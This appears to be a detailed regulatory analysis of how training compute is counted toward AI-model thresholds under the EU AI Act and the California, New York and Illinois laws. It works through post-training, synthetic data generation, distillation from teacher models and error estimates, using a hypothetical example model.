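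This method is not strictly reinforcement learning, but California's definition covers it as fine-tuning. In the EU it counts because it updates the model's parameters. The amount of compute involved could almost never determine whether a model passes a threshold, and Erben and colleagues would not require developers to track such items in detail if together they made up less than 20 per cent of the total. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption. Erben and colleagues also warn that small training stages can change specific abilities that matter for safety, so they would let regulators ask for details of any stage, whatever its size.

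Developers use the same methods to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, a provider might claim that this compute does not count, because it is meant to restrict the model and not to "enhance the capabilities". One policy argument for an exemption is that a developer just below the threshold might otherwise cut back on safety training to stay there.

The claim is weak under the guidelines, which include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, whatever its purpose. The sentence in California's law does not mention purpose. Erben and colleagues advise against an exemption because safety and capability are hard to separate, and training for one may improve the other. For example, in the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek combined rewards for correct reasoning with rewards from its preference models, which it used only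 in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. A single update could therefore improve both reasoning and safety, with no sound way to divide the operations between the two.

Unlike post-training, evaluations do not change the model. The Commission excludes "purely diagnostic processes", such as model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In California, compute used to test a finished model does not count as training compute. Evaluations also use little compute. If the example model wrote a million test answers of 10,000 tokens each, it would use 8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.01 per cent of its pre-training compute.

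The word "purely" limits the exclusion. If red-teamers collect a million harmful answers and the developer uses them to train the model to refuse, the compute that generated those answers contributes to the finished model. A developer who wants to rely on the exclusion should keep records that separate answers used only for testing from answers used for training.

### Compute used after release

A reasoning model also uses compute each time it answers a question, and longer answers are often better. Part of o1's advantage over GPT-4o came from this extra compute. Epoch AI finds that when a model can already solve a task some of the time, using more compute to answer often improves results more efficiently than more reinforcement learning does, although reinforcement learning can also make new tasks possible. Tools also add ability without any training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did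 considerably better with tools than without them, and that Anthropic's Claude Code turns a general model into a much stronger programming assistant.

Compute used to answer users does not count toward the total, because the EU and the American states count only computation used for training. Counting it would also be impractical, because the threshold is meant to identify a model before release, when nobody knows how much people will use it. The total would then depend on a model's popularity as well as its capability. If the example model wrote 100 million answers a day, averaging 5,000 tokens, it would use 4 × 10^23 FLOP daily. Counting that compute would make it a frontier model in California after about 20 days, even though its parameters had not changed.

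A threshold that leaves out the compute used to run a model treats the model the same whether it runs for ten seconds or ten hours to produce an answer. Regulators can account for the extra ability that comes from running longer by testing models with generous limits on answer length and with the tools that customers will have. Changing how they count training compute would not help, because this extra ability depends on how people run the model.

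Training and use are hard to separate when a developer trains on customer conversations. Suppose users rate the example model's answers and the developer uses those conversations for reinforcement learning. The compute used for the updates counts in California, and in the EU under the Commission's lifecycle rule. The compute used to generate the answers is harder to classify, because the same forward passes served a customer and produced a rollout. In California, the developer could fairly argue that it generated the answers for the customer and would have done so anyway. The Commission's general rule does not depend on purpose. Its wording covers any compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which would include the compute used to generate answers the developer trained on and, by analogy with discarded synthetic data, perhaps answers it considered and rejected.

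## Counting the compute that generates synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it has just written. Developers also have models write text in bulk, store it, and add it to the data for a later training run. The forward passes that produce this stored text run in a separate job, often on a different model and sometimes months earlier, so neither the architecture formula for the new model nor the logs of its training run include them.

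### How developers make synthetic text

A developer usually starts with a large set of prompts. A prompt might ask for a step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem or a textbook passage on a given topic. A generator model responds to each prompt, often several times. Programs and other models remove duplicates, wrong answers and poor writing, and the developer mixes what remains with text written by people. Epoch AI notes that Moonshot also used models to create whole practice environments for Kimi K2's post-training, including tools, tasks and marking criteria.

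Developers may discard most of the synthetic data they generate. Erben and colleagues describe one developer who keeps the best of 10 responses and another who keeps the best of 100. The second uses ten times as many operations to get one response.

In the example model's case, the teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and wrote five tokens for every one the developer kept. The compute behind each kept token was:

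Generating it: 5 × 2 × (1 × 10^12) = 1.0 × 10^13 FLOP

Training on it: 6 × (4 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP

Generating the data took about four times as much compute as training on it, and the pre-training figure of 6.0 × 10^25 includes only the training. The generator also uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each prompt token it processes. The example leaves this out, which is reasonable if the prompts are short.

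### The EU rule

The European Commission counts the compute for forward passes that generate synthetic data if the data is not publicly accessible, even when the provider discards some of that data. In its example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts because the provider needed all of them to select those 10.

Two kinds of compute are exempt. The first is compute that generated publicly accessible data, because developers may be unable to distinguish such data from other public data. The second is compute for experiments in generating synthetic data, if the experiments fail and the provider discards the results. The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft was less specific. Orrick lists the fuller instructions on synthetic data and the exemption for public data among the changes in the final version.

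The rule applies when a provider checks whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The 10^23 test for general-purpose models uses a narrower measure, which counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Generating synthetic data before training probably falls outside that measure. A developer who trained a small model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP and used another 3 × 10^22 to generate its data would therefore probably remain below 10^23.

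It can be hard to tell a failed experiment from ordinary filtering. Suppose 2 trillion of the example model's 4 trillion discarded tokens came from prompts that the engineers abandoned because a small test model got worse when trained on the results. That fits the exemption, and the developer would count 3 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. If a program had instead scored all 5 trillion tokens together and kept the top fifth, all 5 trillion would count, even if it kept nothing from those prompts. The developer ends up with the same text in both cases. The count depends on whether people abandoned a method or a filter selected from its output, which only the developer's records can show.

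### Published, bought and shared data

The guidelines do not say when data has to become public, so their wording allows a developer to post a dataset online the day before training and claim the exemption. The reason for the exemption does not support this, since a developer can easily distinguish its own dataset from the rest of the web. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation without any exception for public data, so the Court of Justice could reject the claim even if the Commission accepted it.

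Publishing also gives competitors the data. If the teacher ran at 10 per cent of an H100's peak speed and a chip-hour cost $2, the example model's synthetic text cost about $56 million to generate. Few developers would give that data away to stay below a threshold, although one just above 10^25 might publish a smaller dataset to get below it.

If a developer publishes only the text it kept, the better reading is that all the compute used to generate the data is exempt, including the compute behind the discarded text. One could argue that this last part still counts because the discarded text remains private. But the Commission's rule on discarded data applies only if the model trained on data that is not publicly accessible, and a model trained on the published text did not. Anyone else who downloaded the dataset also could not find out how much text the developer had discarded.

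The compute used to generate data bought privately from another firm counts, because the rule depends on whether the data is public, not on who generated it. Erben and colleagues warn against applying different rules to companies that generate their data and companies that buy it. They would exclude the generation compute in both cases, whereas the Commission's wording includes it in both. A buyer, however, sees only the finished product. If the example model's developer had bought its trillion tokens, it could have estimated the compute used to write them, but not the compute used to write the four trillion the seller discarded. It would need the seller to supply that figure, preferably as a term of the contract.

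A developer may also use one synthetic dataset to train several models. The guidelines do not divide the compute that generated the data between those models, and each model's total should probably include all of it. The Commission treats reused weights this way. Nothing is counted twice, because the threshold applies to each model separately. If developers could divide the compute, a company could lower its main model's total by training nine small models on the same data.

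A developer might leave some text unused without rejecting it. For example, it might draw 1 trillion tokens at random from a stock of 5 trillion good ones and save the rest for another model. The Commission counts discarded samples because the provider needed them to find the good ones. That reasoning does not extend to tokens the developer saved without comparing them with others, so it could reasonably count only the compute used to generate the trillion tokens it drew.

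### Models that filter or rewrite human text

Developers also run models over text that people wrote. A filtering model reads a web page and gives it a score for quality. It produces no training text, so the rule on synthetic data does not cover it, but the Commission's general rule includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and better data does contribute. Erben and colleagues would exclude data preprocessing. The dispute rarely matters, because developers choose small models for this work. A filter with 1 billion parameters that read 100 trillion tokens would use:

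2 × (1 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 0.3 per cent of the example model's pre-training compute. If the developer had used the 1-trillion-parameter teacher as the filter, filtering would have taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the pre-training compute.

In rewriting, a model turns a badly written page into a clearer one. The facts may come from a person, but a model wrote the new text, so the rule on synthetic data applies unless the developer publishes the result. Rewriting takes more compute per generated token than writing from a short prompt, because the model has to process the original. To rewrite 1 trillion tokens at about the same length, the teacher would use 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP to process the original text and the same amount again to write the new version.

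### Whether the American laws include it

The counting sentence in California, New York and Illinois does not name synthetic data, so the argument for including it depends on the words "computing for". That argument is strongest for text that the developer generated, or paid another firm to generate, for one particular model. It is weaker for text from an existing stock, and weaker still for a dataset that a seller offers to everyone, because nobody did that computing for this run. The three states do not exempt public data, but an exemption would make little difference for text from strangers. If a developer published a dataset it had made for its own run, the compute would still count under this argument. The same argument covers data for later stages, because the sentence also includes computing for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

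If generating synthetic data counts under the state laws, discarded text should count too, since the developer generated it for the same run. A developer might answer that the model was "trained using" only the text the developer kept, which would limit the count to the compute for those trillion tokens. The wording gives this compromise little support, because if "computing for the original training run" includes preparing data, it includes all of that preparation.

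For the example model, the two possible amounts are:

All generated text: 2 × (1 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Kept text only: 2 × (1 × 10^12) × (1 × 10^12) = 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Pre-training and reinforcement learning had already brought the total to 9.2 × 10^25.

| What the developer counts | Generation (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generation | 0 | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
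| Kept text only | 0.2 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^25 | No |
| All text except 2 trillion tokens from a failed experiment | 0.6 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 | No |
| All generated text | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

The model is a frontier model only if the compute used to generate more than three-quarters of the discarded text counts. In the EU, the model exceeds the threshold in every row.

### How much compute real models use

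The amount of generation relative to pre-training depends on two ratios:

generation ÷ pre-training = 1/3 × (generator's parameters ÷ new model's parameters) × (tokens generated ÷ tokens trained on)

Only active parameters are counted, and the one-third comes from dividing the 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generating text by the 6 for training. For the example model, the generator is 2.5 times as large as the new model and wrote a fifth as many tokens as the new model trained on, so generation took one-sixth as much compute as pre-training.

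Epoch AI's estimate for phi-4 was higher, at about a quarter. Phi-4 is a small model that learnt from a much stronger one, GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. If GPT-4o had 15 times as many active parameters, generating text equal to only 5 per cent of phi-4's training tokens would account for the quarter. A company training one of the largest models has no generator 15 times larger. If its generator were the same size as the new model, the company would have to generate three-quarters as many tokens as it trained on to reach the same share. Phi-4 is therefore a poor guide to the largest models, unless their developers discard most of what they generate. Phi-4 is far below 10^25 FLOP whether or not generation counts.

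For Tülu 405B, released in 2025, Erben and colleagues give enough detail for an upper estimate of one stage. Preference training used about 150 million tokens of answers. Suppose every answer had come from a model as large as Tülu, and the Allen Institute for AI had generated ten for each one it used:

2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

That is 0.003 per cent of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model. The compute used to generate synthetic data for fine-tuning is probably always too small to determine whether a model passes a threshold at this scale. Generating synthetic data for pre-training can take enough compute to make a difference, but developers of the largest models seldom publish how much they generated or which model wrote it.

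Epoch AI's published estimates of training compute include pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data generation, so a provider following the Commission's rule could calculate a noticeably higher figure for the same model.

### Microsoft's objection

On 23 June 2025, before the Commission settled the rule, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent Germany's economy ministry a document titled *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. In it, the company asked the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count. The document does not name its author, but the German parliament's register of lobbyists identifies it as Microsoft's (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). The Commission's consultation had closed a month earlier. Microsoft may have sent the same text to Brussels,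 since it answers one of the consultation's questions.

Microsoft argued that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection with the data in the final training mixture. A generated dataset is unlikely to be included in full, and the company called it "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute behind the portion that is included.

The final rule avoids the second difficulty, because a provider that counts every sample it generated does not have to isolate the compute for the ones it kept. It needs the total number of tokens and the size of the generator. It has to isolate a portion only when part of a dataset is exempt, for example because it came from a failed experiment. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* also describes training compute as "readily trackable", partly because providers must already track it to work out energy consumption.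 Large-scale data generation runs on the same kinds of chips, and someone pays for the time used, so its compute can probably be tracked too.

Erben and colleagues make a better case against counting. The same text can take very different amounts of compute to generate, depending on how strict the filter was, and a person could have written it with no compute at all. A model trained on the text would turn out the same in each case. Generated text is also useful for other models, so they regard making it as closer to building a dataset than to training. They add that it is difficult to audit a dataset for synthetic text or to work out which model wrote it. They concede that Recital 111 supports counting. The Commission could hardly have granted Microsoft's request in guidelines that interpret a law whose preamble lists synthetic data generation.

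Another, more practical reason to count this compute is that leaving it out would give developers an incentive to reorganise reinforcement learning into large, delayed batches. Suppose a developer has a model write 16 answers to each of a million problems, then trains the model on the correct ones. If the developer updates the model after each batch, this is reinforcement learning, and the compute for writing the answers counts even under the test that Erben and colleagues propose. If the developer stores the correct answers and trains on them a month later, they are reusable synthetic data, and the compute for writing them might not count under the same test.

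Synthetic data can also add a great deal of capability. Erben and colleagues cite research in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. The additional compute was about 2 per cent of that used in the original training. Models had previously needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80 per cent, which the researchers treated as a strong result. The gain is on a single benchmark, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, but it shows that a count of the new model's own training can miss much of the reason for its ability. Counting the operations used to generate the data may not measure the missing part any better, because a stricter filter can multiply those operations without improving the data in proportion.

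### What a developer would need to record

Most of the rule's uncertainties are easy to resolve if the developer keeps records when it generates the data, but hard to resolve afterwards. For each job, the developer should record which model generated the text, its active parameters, and the number of input and output tokens. It should also record the job's purpose, which may determine whether the job counts in California, and whether any unused text was rejected by a filter, left over from an abandoned method, or not needed yet. Each dataset also needs a label, including the date of any publication, that is copied into the records of every model trained on it.

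A developer who uses another company's model over the internet can count the tokens from its bills but may not know the model's size. If the example model's developer knew only that the teacher had between 500 billion and 2 trillion active parameters, its estimate for generation would range from 0.5 to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would then be between 9.7 × 10^25 and 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the states' threshold. The developer could ask the other company for the number of active parameters or the operations per token. Either figure would let it determine whether the total crosses the threshold, without revealing anything else about the model's design.

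## Counting the compute that trained a teacher model

The developer of the example model can work out how much compute its teacher used to write five trillion tokens. A much larger amount went into making the teacher able to write them. The teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and learnt from 30 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The teacher's training compute is three times the compute used to pre-train the example model, and it exceeds the American states' threshold of 10^26 by itself. If it counts toward the example model's total, that model is a frontier model regardless of how the developer treats rollouts, discarded text and the abandoned branch.

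### The three costs of distillation

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run the teacher, and train the student. Training the teacher takes the same amount of compute whether the teacher is used for one student or fifty. The compute for running the teacher grows with the amount of material it produces for the student. Training the student takes the usual 6 operations per parameter per token, wherever the material comes from.

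When the teacher writes plain text, the student sees only the words that the teacher chose. Soft labels carry more. Suppose a training text begins "The doctor checked the patient's" and continues with "pulse". In ordinary pre-training, the software adjusts the model to make "pulse" more likely. A teacher reading the same opening might give "pulse" 40 per cent, "temperature" 30, "chart" 20 and "piano" almost nothing. The soft label is the full set of these percentages, one for every token in the vocabulary. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, the two kinds of training try to minimise different quantities:

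Plain text: −log q(actual next token)

Soft labels: −Σ p(token) × log q(token), summed over the vocabulary

The second quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. From one position in the text, the student learns that three continuations are reasonable and roughly how reasonable each is. To learn this from plain text, it would need many similar sentences with different endings.

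A teacher can produce soft labels for text that people wrote, because it only has to read the text. That takes one forward pass per token, so the cost relative to the student's own training on the same tokens depends only on the sizes of the two models:

soft labels ÷ student's training = 1/3 × (teacher's parameters ÷ student's parameters)

When the teacher is three times the student's size, producing the labels takes as much compute as training the student. The example model's teacher only wrote text, which took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If it had labelled all 25 trillion pre-training tokens instead, it would have used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

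A student model can learn a great deal with little training compute of its own. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Training it took 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT, but part of that saving came from building the student out of some of BERT's own layers. Both models are also tiny by current standards. Distillation clearly saves compute, but 3 per cent is a poor guide to how much a large student trained from scratch would need.

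### The EU's exclusion for parent models

The European Commission's guidelines allow providers to leave "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" out of the cumulative total. The example model's provider may therefore leave the 1.8 × 10^26 out of the model's EU total.

The training compute of the example model's teacher seems not to count, even if the teacher merely wrote synthetic data. The guidelines don't define distillation, so someone could object that such a teacher was never a "parent" and that its training might count under the Commission's general rule on compute that contributes to capabilities. But for synthetic data, the guidelines count only the forward passes that generated it. It would also be odd to count a teacher's training when the student saw only its text but not when the student learnt from its full probabilities.

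The exclusion covers training the parent model but does not mention running it. Under the general rule, forward passes that produce soft labels probably count, since they contribute directly to what the student learns. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues likewise would count the compute a frozen teacher uses to produce soft labels, but not the compute that trained it.

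Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to produce soft labels because, they argue, the labels belong to a particular student's training and another developer could not easily reuse them. This is true of some methods, such as on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token, so the labels depend on what the student can do at that moment. But labels for a fixed set of web pages don't depend on the student, so a developer could store them and later train another student with the same vocabulary. Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic text because it is reusable, and by that test these labels should be excluded too. They acknowledge in an annex that distillation raises measurement questions that still need separate treatment.

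The law firm DLA Piper describes the EU rule differently. It says that distilled or quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take into account the compute used to create the original. This is right for quantised models, which store the original's parameters with fewer bits, because the guidelines count the training of any weights that a model reuses. For a student with new parameters, DLA Piper's summary contradicts the exclusion in the text that the Commission approved on 18 July 2025. The summary is especially hard to support at 10^23, where the Commission uses its narrower measure, because training the teacher did not update the student's parameters.

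The summary may come from another passage in the same guidelines. The Commission explains there that it defines "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends. A reader could infer from this and the lifecycle rule that a provider's student model is legally the same model as its teacher, and so takes on the teacher's compute and classification.

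The two passages are consistent if the way the provider made the student determines whether it begins its own lifecycle. A student with new parameters and a large pre-training run of its own does begin one, and the exclusion keeps the teacher's training compute out of its total. If the provider instead removes layers from the teacher and restores its performance with a short round of distillation, there is no new pre-training run, so the result is a later stage of the teacher. If the teacher has systemic risk, so does the smaller version. The guidelines don't clearly cover a student with new parameters but only a brief training run, and its provider should ask the Commission before relying on the exclusion.

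### New York's clause on distilled models

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered distilled models without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the new model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

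The Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Because the definition included output, it covered training on plain text as well as soft labels. Compute cost meant the price of the final training run at average American cloud rates. At about $12.5 million for 10^25 operations, the price calculated earlier for 40 per cent utilisation, $5 million pays for 4 × 10^24 operations, so the clause effectively set a threshold for distilled models about 25 times lower than 10^26.

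At the same price, the example model's teacher would have cost $225 million, so it would have been a frontier model under the first definition. The student's pre-training would have cost $75 million, so the student would have qualified under the second definition if its capabilities were similar to the teacher's. The Act did not specify how similar. A developer would have had to test the student before knowing whether the law applied, so the second definition loses one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

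The clause also had gaps. It covered only students of models that met the first definition, so it did not cover a student's student. The duties applied only to "large developers", meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that trained both the example model and its teacher would easily have exceeded that threshold. A company that used someone else's teacher and spent $75 million would have had a frontier model but no duties, unless its reinforcement learning also counted as part of the "final training run". In practice, the clause would mainly have covered the smaller versions that leading companies make of their own large models.

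Accounts of this version differ. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the clause as covering any model distilled from a frontier model and puts the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer. That placement matches another print of the bill from the New York State Senate, but not the print that the 2026 amendment identifies as the original law.

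When Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed in March 2026 repealed the whole article, including the distillation clause. Cooley attributes most of the changes to a wish to match California's law. The findings at the start of the New York State Senate's print of the amendment don't mention distillation, and no public explanation addresses that clause specifically. The phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" is a fair example of the vagueness the governor objected to, but that is an inference.

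Besides the definition, the repeal removed the original Act's requirement that a large developer describe how it would test whether its model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Since distilled models could be frontier models, this included the risk that others would distil from the developer's model. Under the original Act, unauthorised use of a frontier model could also be a reportable safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended list of incidents covers theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers does not require access to the weights.

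The case for including the teacher's training was already weak under the counting sentence that all three states now share, and New York's repeal weakens it slightly further. By contrast, running a teacher to produce soft labels for a planned run, often on the same chips and at the same time, is more obviously "computing for the original training run" than having a model write text months earlier.

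| Cost | Example model (FLOP) | EU guidelines | Erben and colleagues | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1.8 × 10^26 | Excluded | Excluded | Probably does not count |
| Running the teacher to write text | 1.0 × 10^25 | Counts if the text is private | Excluded | Arguable |
| Running the teacher for soft labels on all pre-training tokens | 5.0 × 10^25, if used | Probably counts | Counts | Probably counts |
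| Training the student, including reinforcement learning | 9.2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |

If the example model used soft labels for all its pre-training data, its total would be 1.42 × 10^26 operations before counting any synthetic text, and it would be a frontier model in all three states.

### Llama 4 and its teacher

Meta's Llama 4 models show how much can depend on the cost of running a teacher. By Meta's published figures, Maverick, the middle-sized model, has 17 billion active parameters and learnt from about 22 trillion tokens. Its teacher, Behemoth, has 288 billion active parameters. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the dataset that Meta described for the Llama 4 family, the architecture formula gives:

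Training Maverick: 6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training Behemoth: 6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Running Behemoth over all of Maverick's tokens: 2 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Maverick's own training compute is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Adding Behemoth's training compute would put it far above the threshold, but the guidelines exclude Behemoth's training from the count. Even without it, the forward passes Behemoth would run to produce a full set of soft labels would be enough to take Maverick over the threshold.

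It therefore matters whether Meta ran those passes separately. Epoch AI notes that Maverick was "codistilled", meaning that it learnt from its teacher, Behemoth, while Behemoth was still in training. Training Behemoth on a piece of text already required a forward pass over it, and that pass produced the probabilities that Maverick needed. Meta says that these passes covered most of Maverick's training data and that it ran Behemoth again only for the rest.

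Under the EU guidelines, the shared passes look like compute used to train the parent model, Behemoth, so they would be excluded, while the extra passes would count. The shared passes arguably also contributed to Maverick's capabilities, which would bring them under the general rule, but the specific exclusion should prevail. The result is awkward because the count then depends on when the distillation happens. If Meta had finished training Behemoth and then run it over the same text, Maverick's total would have been about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Distilling during Behemoth's training keeps most of that compute out of the count, although Maverick is trained in much the same way.

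Erben and colleagues would count the training of both models if each depended on the other. That doesn't seem to apply here, because Meta described Maverick as learning from Behemoth and not the reverse.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

At DeepSeek, the teaching ran in both directions between V3 and R1. The company pre-trained one base model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and built R1 from it with reinforcement learning, which added at most a few per cent to that compute. It built the chat version of V3 from the same base and fine-tuned it partly on worked solutions written by an internal model from the R1 series. R1's fine-tuning data in turn included material that DeepSeek had prepared for V3.

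Suppose a rule required developers to add the teacher's total to the student's. R1's total is about 3.1 × 10^24, so V3's would be its own 3 × 10^24 plus R1's 3.1 × 10^24, or 6.1 × 10^24. That sum counts the base run twice. If V3 also counts as a teacher of R1, R1's total must include V3's 6.1 × 10^24, which raises V3's total again, and the calculation never ends.

The remedy is to list the training runs behind a model and count each one once, as Erben and colleagues recommend for merged models with a shared base. V3's total then includes the base run, a small amount of fine-tuning and, if a rule counts the training of teachers, R1's reinforcement learning, which comes to about 3.1 × 10^24. Neither this total nor the double-counted one is near a threshold, but with a base run of 6 × 10^24, double counting would give more than 1.2 × 10^25 and put the model over the EU's threshold when it should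 be well below it.

Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, V3 and R1 are one model, because one provider developed both from the same large pre-training run. The exclusion for parent models applies even if the parent "coincides with the concerned model", so it covers a model that learns from another version of itself. The sensible reading is that the provider counts the shared pre-training once, as with the same wording for reward models.

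### Learning from a rival's model

Many developers train their models using a teacher model that belongs to another developer, as Microsoft did for phi-4. Some firms may do so without permission, through an ordinary paid account. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this.

A paid interface normally returns text, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, so the student's developer rarely gets full soft labels. The developer also gets little information about the teacher's compute. Training compute is harder to estimate than the compute used to run the teacher, because the developer needs to know the amount of training data as well as the teacher's size, and the two uncertainties multiply. If the teacher has between 500 billion and 2 trillion active parameters, as in the earlier example, and was trained on 15 to 60 trillion tokens, its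 pre-training took between 4.5 × 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a 16-fold range.

Erben and colleagues observe that developers' ability to measure compute limits what a definition of cumulative compute can include, and they give closed models behind an interface as an example. A firm that has broken a rival's terms of service also has a strong reason not to name its teacher in a compute report. New York's original clause would have required less information, because the student's developer needed to know only whether the teacher was a frontier model, not how much compute had trained it. Whether a teacher is a frontier model is becoming easier to determine now that California requires developers to publish a report when they release one. Applying the clause would still depend on the developer admitting which model it had used.

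### Whether the teacher's training should count

The main argument for counting the teacher's compute is that the thresholds use compute as a sign of capability, and a good teacher gives a student more capability for each operation of the student's own training. Epoch AI warns that totals based on the student's run alone will understate what distilled models can do, and that the error will grow as distillation becomes standard practice. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, adds that models with identical capabilities may end up under different rules. A company could also train one very large teacher, never sell it, and earn its revenue from students that each stay below the threshold.

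However, adding the teacher's compute replaces an underestimate with an overestimate, because a small student can't hold everything that a large teacher has learnt. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models from other companies on about 800,000 of R1's answers. If those answers averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through a model with 7 billion parameters took about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Counting R1's training would add about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 18,000 times as much. If the teacher had instead used as much training compute as the example model's teacher, the same small model would count as a frontier model, and so would any model that a university fine-tuned on a few thousand of that teacher's answers.

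Models that share a base each count the whole base run, so it is not necessarily a mistake to count a teacher's training run toward every student. But every parameter of a model built on a base started in the base run, while a teacher may influence a student a lot or a little. Teacher-written text made up 1 trillion of the example model's 25 trillion pre-training tokens, yet counting the teacher's training in full would add almost twice as much compute as the developer used for all of the student's training.

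Dividing the teacher's compute equally among its students doesn't help much. Without any synthetic text, the example model is 0.8 × 10^25 short of the 10^26 threshold. An equal share of the teacher's training compute would put it over the threshold if the teacher had 22 students, but not if it had 23. The developer would have to know how many other models had been trained from the same teacher, and its model's total would fall whenever someone trained another. Dividing the compute by the number of tokens the teacher generates has the same problem, because nobody knows that number until the owner retires the teacher.

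Excluding the compute used to train the teacher is therefore more workable, but it leaves a gap in coverage for large, capable student models. That gap matters less where a law has another way to cover those models.

### Other ways to reach a distilled model

In the EU, the Commission can designate a distilled model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The number of users is a useful criterion, since developers often make distilled models to serve many people cheaply. The heavier duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

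Designation is limited because the Commission must first notice the model and gather evidence, probably after release, whereas the compute threshold can require a provider to notify the Commission before training finishes. The Commission also doesn't treat the capabilities of "the most advanced models" as a fixed level, so a student that matches last year's leading model may no longer qualify on capability alone.

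The EU may also be able to regulate a teacher that its developer never sells. According to the guidelines, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A company that sells only students arguably uses their teacher this way. It could reply that distillation is part of developing the students, and that the AI Act exempts models used for research and development before they reach the market. The guidelines don't settle which of these readings is correct.

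The American states have no such power. Their laws apply to an unreleased teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large developer must report on the risks of using it internally. But if the developer releases a student trained with fewer operations, it does not have to issue a transparency report for the student, even if the student closely matches the teacher. In New York, the office that administers the law must recommend any updates to it in annual reports starting in 2028. It could propose restoring a distillation clause, which the legislature would have to enact.

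## Estimating, documenting and checking the total

After deciding which activities count, a developer must choose a method for estimating the compute used by each one, record its assumptions, add up the results and state how far off the total could be. For the example model, the compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning and all the generated text comes to 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 2 per cent above the American states' threshold, so a small error could change whether the model exceeds it.

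### A method for each line

A developer knows its model's size and can log the tokens the model processes, so the architecture formula suits both pre-training and reinforcement learning. For synthetic text, the developer may have to guess the size of the model that generated it. The uncertainties below are invented but plausible for a developer with good records.

| Line | Basis | Estimate (FLOP) | Uncertainty (FLOP) |
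|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Logged tokens, known size | 6.0 × 10^25 | ± 0.3 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | Logged tokens, known size | 3.2 × 10^25 | ± 0.6 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic text | Logged tokens, estimated teacher size | 1.0 × 10^25 | ± 0.5 × 10^25 |

If all three errors were in the same direction, the total would be off by 1.4 × 10^25. Independent errors partly cancel, and the usual rule for combining them (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives about 0.8 × 10^25, or a range from 9.4 × 10^25 to 1.10 × 10^26. These errors are not fully independent, because a wrong parameter count would shift the first two lines together. The threshold falls within the range under both calculations. The smallest line adds more uncertainty than pre-training, the largest, so the developer would reduce the uncertainty more by finding out the teacher's size than by refining the pre-training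 figure.

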